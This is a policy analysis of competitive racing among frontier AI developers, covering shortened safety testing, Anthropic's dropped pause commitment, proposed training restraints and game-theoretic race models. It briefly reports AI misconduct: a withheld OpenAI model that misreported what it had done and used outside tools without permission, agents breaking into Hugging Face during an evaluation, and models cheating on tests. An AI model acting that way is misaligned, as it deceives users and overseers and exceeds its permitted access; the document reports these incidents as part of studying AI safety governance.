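# Racing pressure at the AI frontier and whether limits on training relieve it

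## The argument, the objection and the terms

Racing pressure is the incentive to give up safety work for speed because a rival may get ahead. In artificial intelligence it acts on the companies that train the most capable models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States, with a group of Chinese developers some months behind them. It also acts on governments that treat a national lead in AI as a matter of security. The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, including those that only their developers can use. Proposals to pause or slow AI go back to at least 2023. In 2026 the idea won support inside the leading companies under the name of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it. Part of its appeal is that rivals who slow down together could do safety work that each thinks would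 make it fall behind if it slowed down alone.

The argument is that the first developer to reach a new level of capability expects to gain something the next one will not, such as customers, investment or, for a state, a lead that others may never reverse. Working faster improves the odds of getting there first, and safety work slows a developer down. During a month of testing, the model earns nothing and a rival may release first. Safety work also uses computing power (compute) that could have gone into making models more capable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common name for this double burden, the "alignment tax". Each developer bears the whole burden of its own caution, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower chance of disaster. Each therefore does less safety work than they would all choose if they decided together.

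Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put the idea into a mathematical model in 2016, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is one of several later papers that build on it. The *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which 1,224 people inside the companies signed in the summer of 2026, similarly describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

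There is also some behavioural evidence from a race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The pattern may not hold for people running AI companies. If it does, the main worry is the developer in second or third place, and an agreement that locks in the current order would leave that developer behind.

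The weakest step is the claim that safety work slows a company down, because some of it doesn't. A coding agent that deletes its user's files is unsafe and also hard to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should increase safety spending for many kinds of accident. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which companies copy one another's safety practices because recruits and sometimes customers ask for them, though he also calls the race to the bottom "very real". Extra safety research also doesn't have to displace capabilities research, the experiments and training that make a company's models more capable. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that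 a company can instead take the compute from its customers, which worsens their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Racing pressure therefore most threatens work that customers never see, such as research on rare catastrophic failures, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says the frontier companies neglect.

If racing pressure comes from fear that someone else will pull ahead, an agreement that stops anyone from pulling ahead should remove it. A developer can test for another month without falling behind if no rival can use that month to train something better. The obvious way to achieve this is a training restraint, meaning any rule or agreement that limits, delays or slows the training of more capable models.

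### Two objections

If an agreement limits some activities but companies can still gain customers or capability through others, they will compete there and still have a reason to hurry. This shift is called displacement. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw the conditions for it in existing law: governments were writing rules on the assumption that capability comes from ever larger training runs, while companies were turning to models that reason at length when they answer. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes a less visible form. If an agreement delays training runs but research on better methods continues, companies keep competing without visible results. They build up a stock of unused improvements, a "software overhang", which could produce a sudden burst of progress once training resumes.

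Outside pressure comes from those the agreement does not bind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Pressure can come from near-frontier models as well as foreign governments. These models are some months behind the frontier, and many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. No agreement can recall them. Even if signatories trust each other completely, they may lose customers to a cheaper model that is nearly as good.

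There are two replies to outside pressure, at least from China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. On this account, China would have less to copy after a halt, because much of its progress comes from using algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American edge is about nine times as much AI compute, which matters more as AI takes over research work. Both replies are about whether a country can slow down without losing its lead. They do less to relieve the racing pressure on the head of a company who expects to lose customers next quarter.

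The two objections call for different remedies. An agreement can address displacement by covering more activities, but displacement could still defeat a narrower treaty even if every developer in the world signed it. Outside pressure calls for more signatories, or for some way to live with the developers who stay out.

### How a company makes and sells a model

Pretraining comes first and usually uses the most compute. The model learns to predict huge quantities of text, code and other data. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Companies compete on the size of the run, the quality of the data and the efficiency of their methods. Safety work at this stage includes filtering dangerous material out of the data and protecting the finished parameters from theft. A company in a hurry can do too little of both.

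Post-training turns that raw predictor into a product. It includes training on examples of good answers, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. A company can post-train the same model repeatedly, making it more capable each time without a new pretraining run. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do the same. Most of the training meant to make a model honest and controllable also happens at this stage, as do many of the tests for dangerous abilities, so a company trying to save a few weeks would naturally cut time from this work.

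Inference is running the trained model. Companies compete at this stage on price, response time and capability, since many models do better when they reason for longer or work in teams. The safety work at this stage consists of filters against misuse and systems that monitor AI agents. These use compute for as long as the model runs, so a price war gives a company a reason to cut back on them.

Deployment means putting the model to use, either by releasing it publicly or by using it inside the company that built it. Companies race most visibly over release dates, and the most familiar thing they cut is testing before release. Internal deployment gets less attention, though a company can use a new model for its own research weeks before any customer sees it and before testing is complete.

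The stages also affect one another, because internal models help to build their successors and conversations with customers can become training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's compute: 64% for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for filters against misuse and 4% for research that does not advance capabilities, with most of the rest idle. The 64% includes experiments, data generation and the models that help with both, as well as training, so a rule about the size of training runs affects only part of it.

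### Four kinds of restraint

| Restraint | What it limits | What it can leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training size | The FLOP that go into any one model | Better methods, inference, release dates and, depending on the wording, post-training |
| Pause | Training of more capable models, for a time | Sales of existing models and preparation for the restart |
| Cap on research computing | The share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research | How the company uses that share, and everything it sells |
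| Waiting period | The use of a newly finished model to develop the next one | Training with the help of older models, and often public release |

People use "pause" for measures ranging from one company halting its pretraining to a halt on every improvement in capability. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing the strict version by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. It warns that companies might still stockpile training data beforehand, and that human researchers would go on making inference more efficient. Amodei began his campaign for pacing with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he says that pacing does not mean halting training.

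A cap on research compute lets training continue with less of it. In one version from the AI Futures Project, at least 70% of compute would serve outside customers and 25% would go to published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Larsen and Dean model a looser cap of 15%. Under a waiting period, or deployment lag, a company could use a model for its AI research only some time after the model finished training, perhaps nine months. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find the two about equally good and would combine them if politics allowed, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run. Under a lag, customers would probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, which the AI Futures Project counts as a benefit because society sees what is coming. The lag also bears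 on displacement, because it gives the company one more reason to release the model.

Any of the four can be conditional. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes limits on inputs from "safety gates", standards that a developer must meet before going further. The difference matters for racing pressure because a company under a flat limit loses nothing by neglecting safety work, whereas a gate makes safety work the way to go faster, provided the test is hard to pass without doing that work.

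### How far behind the public models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score on a common index. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

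Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the gap on cybersecurity alone was six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

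These figures all understate how far open models are behind the frontier, because they compare open models with released ones, and the companies hold stronger models in private. The lag can also grow without anyone training a new model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by another 29 days because no better open model was released.

The leading companies are closer to each other than to the open models. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169 on Epoch's general index, and Google's best scored 166. In November, Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

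### What cheap near-frontier models do to the prize

A capability becomes commoditised when several suppliers offer it on similar terms, so that having it gives little advantage. Much of what frontier models could do in early 2026 is becoming commoditised. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge open-weight models such as Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading model, at 60% of its price.

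Racing pressure could weaken if anyone can download an equivalent model a few months after each release. Being first would then bring only a few months of extra profit, so developers would have less reason to cut corners.

It could instead concentrate the pressure. If competition drives the price of everything behind the frontier down towards the cost of running it, companies can earn real margins only on work that cheap models cannot yet do. Mozilla's figures suggest that this range of work may be narrow. Both open and closed models could handle tasks that take a person under eight hours, while closed models could also handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, with open models about four months behind. If a company has 93 days before an open model matches its product, 30 extra days of testing use up almost a third of that time.

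How much of its lead a company loses by that delay depends on how its followers improve their models. If they learn mainly by distilling the released model, they can't start until its release, and the company that tests for longer keeps most of its 93-day lead. If they make progress on their own, it loses the full month. A closed rival three index points away may not wait in either case.

If a limit on training held the frontier still, open models would close the gap and frontier companies would lose their margins. They would then have to compete on price, on products built around the model and on how freely they let it act. Some of this competition is harmless, but cheaper monitoring and agents with fewer restrictions are not. Governments have less commercial reasons to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers whether the winner could turn a technological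 lead into a decisive advantage, and warns that officials who feared lagging behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Access to a cheap copy of an older model does little to reduce that fear.

Which of these effects is stronger is an empirical question. We can ask four things about any attempt at restraint, whether it is a naval treaty, a company's own pause or a draft agreement between two governments: what it restrained, what it left free, where competition went, and whether safety work suffered. The last two need separate answers because rivals can start competing over something harmless, and a company can cut its testing short without any agreement pushing it to.

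## Testing time and safety commitments under competition, 2023 to 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing of new models from months to days. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly (2025) identifies them as OpenAI staff and outside testers. Such people know how long testers get, so the story is good evidence that testing became shorter, though they are less likely to know why.

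The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only days with o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and that one of them used the word "reckless".

The Financial Times (2023) had earlier described what OpenAI's six months of testing GPT-4 found. A "red team", people who attack a system to find its faults, probed the model before release. One member, Andrew White, connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and then found somewhere to have it made. OpenAI could block such answers before more people got access. Testers found dangerous capabilities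 in GPT-4 only after two months, according to one of the 2025 sources (a detail Windows Central repeats), so a week of the same kind of testing would have missed them.

The sources also described tests that OpenAI had not run. The company had promised to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by training special versions of its models on custom data and bringing in outside experts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, and that the safety report for o3-mini included such a result only for GPT-4o. The missing tests are more telling than the number of days spent testing, because better tools can make a test faster but aren't a reason to skip it. A former technical employee also objected to testing "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that the company then trains further.

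OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said no standard procedure existed for the special training, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

### Automated tests and faster releases

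Four days after the story, OpenAI published a new version of the policy that governs these tests, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which divides them into two kinds. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with preset scores that indicate when a model may have become dangerous. "Deep dives" are slower and can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. If a model stays under the preset scores, an internal group of OpenAI leaders can decide that it needs nothing more, so it can reach customers without a deep dive.

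OpenAI's reason for relying on automation is that it now releases models more often. Advances in reasoning let it improve a model without a major new training run, and six months of testing would not fit between releases. The pace had increased further by September 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and two smaller models a couple of weeks later, with another flagship planned for October.

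Less testing per model doesn't necessarily mean less testing overall, because a company that releases small improvements can reuse most of what it learned about the previous version. GPT-4, by contrast, was new in almost every respect. This defence is weak for o3, because the framework cites the step from o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, to o3 as an example of a "generational" improvement.

Automated tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

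Frequent testing can lower the quality of the tests even when nobody is trying to save effort. According to the version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company lengthened the interval between full assessments in October 2024 from three months of accumulated post-training improvements to six. The shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over comprehensive ones and better methods.

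### Outside testers in 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some independent testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article gives no count of these testers and names no models, so it is weaker evidence than the 2025 story. The two stories also cover different groups of testers, and the outside testers started from weeks rather than six months, so the stories can't be combined to show one steady decline.

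The testers also said that larger benchmarks use more compute and are becoming too expensive to build. They said researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testing groups and soon reach its usage limit. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would require models to exploit unpublished software flaws. His company would have to buy those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments are also bidding.

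Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, thinks short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks have a common cause. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, a law guaranteeing access could lengthen the tests even if competition stayed as fierce.

More time before public release would also leave some dangers unaddressed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argued that a clever misaligned model will do harm during training or internal testing. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety evaluation the week before, which gave him an example. In September OpenAI moved towards the same view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety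 documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety work at that point would delay training as well as the launch, so a company in a hurry would have more reason to resent it.

### Who names competition as the cause

The Decoder gives the clearest account of motive in the 2025 story. It reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM and Investing.com mention the same race as background, in their own words. City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the companies are "all in a rush". TechBriefly singles out open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. If so, o3 is a case where pressure from public models near the frontier led a frontier developer to shorten its tests, but the article doesn't say who gave this explanation and is too slight to establish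 it.

In the 2026 Axios article, the journalist brought up the race to market, while the quoted testers talked about compute, access and models cheating on tests more often. It is reasonable to infer that competition shortened their testing windows, but none of the quoted testers said so.

Even the 2025 sources saw mostly the testing side of the launch decision. A tester knows when access began and when the model launched, but may have heard only second-hand why managers chose the date. GPT-4 and o3 also make a poor comparison, because the training methods, the testing tools and the number of serious rivals all changed between them. It would be more informative to follow one company's testing time on similar models as its rivals drew closer or fell behind.

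Faster releases account for much of the pressure on testing, but they are only partly a separate explanation from competition. New training methods made it possible for OpenAI to improve its models every few weeks. A company with no rivals could have saved up those improvements and released them twice a year, so competition probably accounts for some of the pace. There isn't enough evidence in the record to determine how much competition and the new methods each contributed. Still, if frequent releases come from post-training, a cap on the size of training runs would leave testers with as little time as before.

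### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Written policies are better evidence of motive because companies mention their competitors in them. In its updated framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately singled out that line.

The full clause is narrower than the summary. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels at which the framework requires special safeguards. For example, a model has High capability in biology if it gives a novice real help making a known biological threat. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards in that area if it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and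 stays more protective than the rival.

These conditions get easier to meet as other developers' systems get more dangerous. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguards are more protective. The more unprotected systems are in circulation, the less OpenAI adds to the total risk by relaxing its own rules. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because anyone who downloads one can train its safeguards away. Even if a limit on frontier training held perfectly, the justification for weaker safeguards might therefore grow as near-frontier models from outside the agreement crossed the same thresholds.

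In routine launch decisions, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework's public acknowledgement requirement doesn't apply to these judgements.

Safety requirements sometimes rise, too. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The company raised its requirements in the same month that it was rapidly releasing models.

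### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic made the common argument against slowing down alone. It said that if one developer stopped to add safeguards and the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reports, Anthropic cited "heightened competition"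 and the lack of effective regulation.

Here a developer explicitly names racing pressure as a reason for giving up a safety commitment. But Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses and reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation. The company gave other reasons in its announcement: the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected, and nobody can currently meet the strictest security standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. A company might drop an unworkable promise even without rivals, and competition is a more comfortable public explanation than cost.

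Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add a reason concerning honesty. The old policy rewarded Anthropic for not declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the promise was always weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI published its own competitor clause, Anthropic added a broader footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

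In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some of them no longer trust such commitments from AI companies.

Anthropic didn't reduce any safeguard already in place. It committed to keeping its protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what other developers do. It had planned to protect its own future models against theft by hostile states, but instead made that protection a recommendation to the whole industry. The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. The policy does not rule out a pause, and Anthropic chose to delay a training run that November.

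An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would still hold back. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
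| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |

These offers are conditional. An agreement between developers could in principle trigger them, but a limit on training alone probably wouldn't. The second commitment applies only if Anthropic has evidence about its rivals' safety measures, which the size of their training runs doesn't provide. An agreement could trigger the first by freezing the race while Anthropic was clearly ahead, but its rivals would have little reason to sign.

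Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether organisations across the field adopt similar ones. Semafor reports that its chief executive and Anthropic's similarly suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so others may have copied its exemption for when rivals act recklessly, but clauses at three companies don't show that the other nine have the same practice.

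### The race to the top

Anthropic has based much of its strategy on the hope of a race to the top in safety. To encourage one, Amodei writes, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits to a tension, because the method works best for the company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

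There is some evidence that one company's safety commitments lead competitors to make similar ones. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and some companies later added filters against questions about biological weapons. But Anthropic is judging its own influence, and the others might have written such policies anyway as governments took an interest. The filters are more persuasive evidence than the policies because they are a running expense, while a policy document costs little.

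Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, if a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Practices that take little time can spread this way. Six months of testing is much harder to spread, because the first company to adopt it gives its rivals six months to gain ground. Weaker commitments can spread too. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's decision to weaken its commitments as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding the new reports that Anthropic did.

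### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

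Under heavy racing pressure, OpenAI tested a finished model, disliked the result and gave up the launch, so competition doesn't always override safety. The Journal called it a rare case, however. The decision was also easier because both faults would have bothered customers, which makes it weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats rare catastrophic risks that customers would never notice. The timing may have mattered too. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while companies faced new pressure to answer for misuse of their models.

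OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and expected its next models to be more capable than the one it was withholding. The rapid schedule that leaves testers only days per model also means that a company loses less by canceling one.

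## Two models of an AI race and what a limit does in them

So much else changed while OpenAI was shortening its tests that no one can isolate the effect of competition. In a mathematical model, we can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, although the results depend on the assumptions its makers chose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that compete by cutting safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, describes companies that compete by putting more of their compute into capabilities research. Neither model includes displacement, but together they give a fairly precise idea of when a limit on training would make companies more careful.

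### Winning by cutting safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

The winner's safety level is its chance of success, whatever precautions the losers took. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of a working, profitable AI and a 60% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

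A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For companies, it makes more sense to think of enmity as how much they lose if a rival wins than as hostility.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, with a safety level of

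s = Δ / e

up to the maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second-placed team. Teams further back have no effect.

For example, if two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the leader's score is 0.3. The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which gives it an almost 40% chance of success, worth almost 0.4. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of getting half the payoff, worth only 0.3. The follower would therefore compete, and the leader has to cut its safety to stay ahead.

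The leader can stop cutting safety at 0.4, where its score is 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and a win at that level would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by competing. The formula gives the same safety level for the leader: 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

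Both teams would prefer complete safety, which would give the leader 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if they simply promised each other complete safety, the follower could break its promise, win with a safety level just under 0.8 and get almost 0.8. The leader would have no reason to break its promise, because it would win anyway. An agreement in this model therefore has to bind the team in second place. Players in the race game also chose the unsafe option more often when they were in second place.

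### What happens when the gap narrows

If the gap in the example shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. At a gap of 0.05 it is 90%, and with no gap it is 100%. A leader with a gap of 0.5 or more can choose complete safety.

Public near-frontier models can narrow the gap, because a follower can download one, study it and build on it. But in this race model, only the team in second place affects the leader. In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were almost level on Epoch AI's index. An open-weight model three months behind them would affect the leader's safety in the race model only if it helped one of the close rivals catch up or if its developer moved into second place.

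A training restraint can narrow the gap too. Armstrong and colleagues don't include one, but if we add a cap that limits capability to 0.8, the leader drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the follower stays at 0.7, and the gap halves. If the teams still race to finish first, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80% even though both teams obey the cap.

This result is a reason to worry about a limit that holds back the leader but leaves a prize to race for. It isn't a forecast, because the model doesn't include time. In practice, a cap might give researchers time to find better safety methods, which is the main benefit of going slowly in Gan's model.

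A narrower gap isn't always more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, which fits the pattern above. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises that line of work as finding that a larger gap means more risk between bitter enemies, presumably because a state that can't bear to lose will gamble when it is far behind. This qualification seems more relevant to governments than to companies.

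Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This brings the model closer to the present situation, in which a company several months behind can still release something harmful. They find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter to everyone's safety, because caution by either side then also protects its rival.

### Why more information can raise the risk

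Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Their formulas show this for two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, so there is no risk. The average chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

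A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, and a small cut improves its chances of winning only slightly. A team that learns it is weak knows that cutting safety is its best hope. When two teams learn that they are almost level, both know that a small cut could decide the race. Teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut safety, but in this example teams were already completely safe before they learned anything, so this can't offset the added risk in the other cases.

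The effect of information on risk depends on the model's parameters. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% with no information, 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the rule that the highest score always wins with one in which a higher score only improves the odds. Public information is then riskier than private information only when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning.

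AI companies can test a rival's model the day it is released, so they usually know roughly how close they are to each other. Whether this knowledge makes them less careful depends on how much a small lead is worth. If customers switch easily to whichever model is best that month, a small lead doesn't decide the race, and public benchmark scores may do more good than harm.

### The price of a month's delay

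Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies go through it, and their compute doubles every six months. Each puts 5% of its compute into safety research, chooses a share for capabilities research and uses the rest to serve customers.

Delay gives safety researchers time to learn more before each new level of capability, and a year of their work cuts the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means the world spends more months exposed to the models that already exist. In the baseline, the benefit of learning outweighs the added exposure, so going slowly is safer. If safety researchers learned nothing, neither racing companies nor an industry acting together would slow down.

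A catastrophe caused by any company wipes out all three. If they survive, each keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a prize, the gain from commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it, and calls this the company's hurdle. For a racing company the hurdle is

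Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies and r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. κ (kappa) measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the industry will be worth. The baseline has three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half the total.

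Suppose one company waits an extra month. It loses 0.25% of its payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, for a total of 2.75%. The delay also makes the world a little safer, but each company's models carry only a third of the total danger, so one company's delay removes only a third of what the same delay by all three would remove. The company therefore gains from waiting only if a month's delay by all three is worth more than three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In the formula, this is 0.75% for discounting and the shared danger plus 7.5% for the contest.

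Under a common rule, all three companies wait together, so nobody's odds of winning change, and the delay removes all of the danger instead of a third. Each company loses only the 0.25% from getting paid later. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the industry would if it decided jointly.

| Situation | Compute for capabilities research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
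|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with a prize share half as large or a lead half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Separate decisions, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

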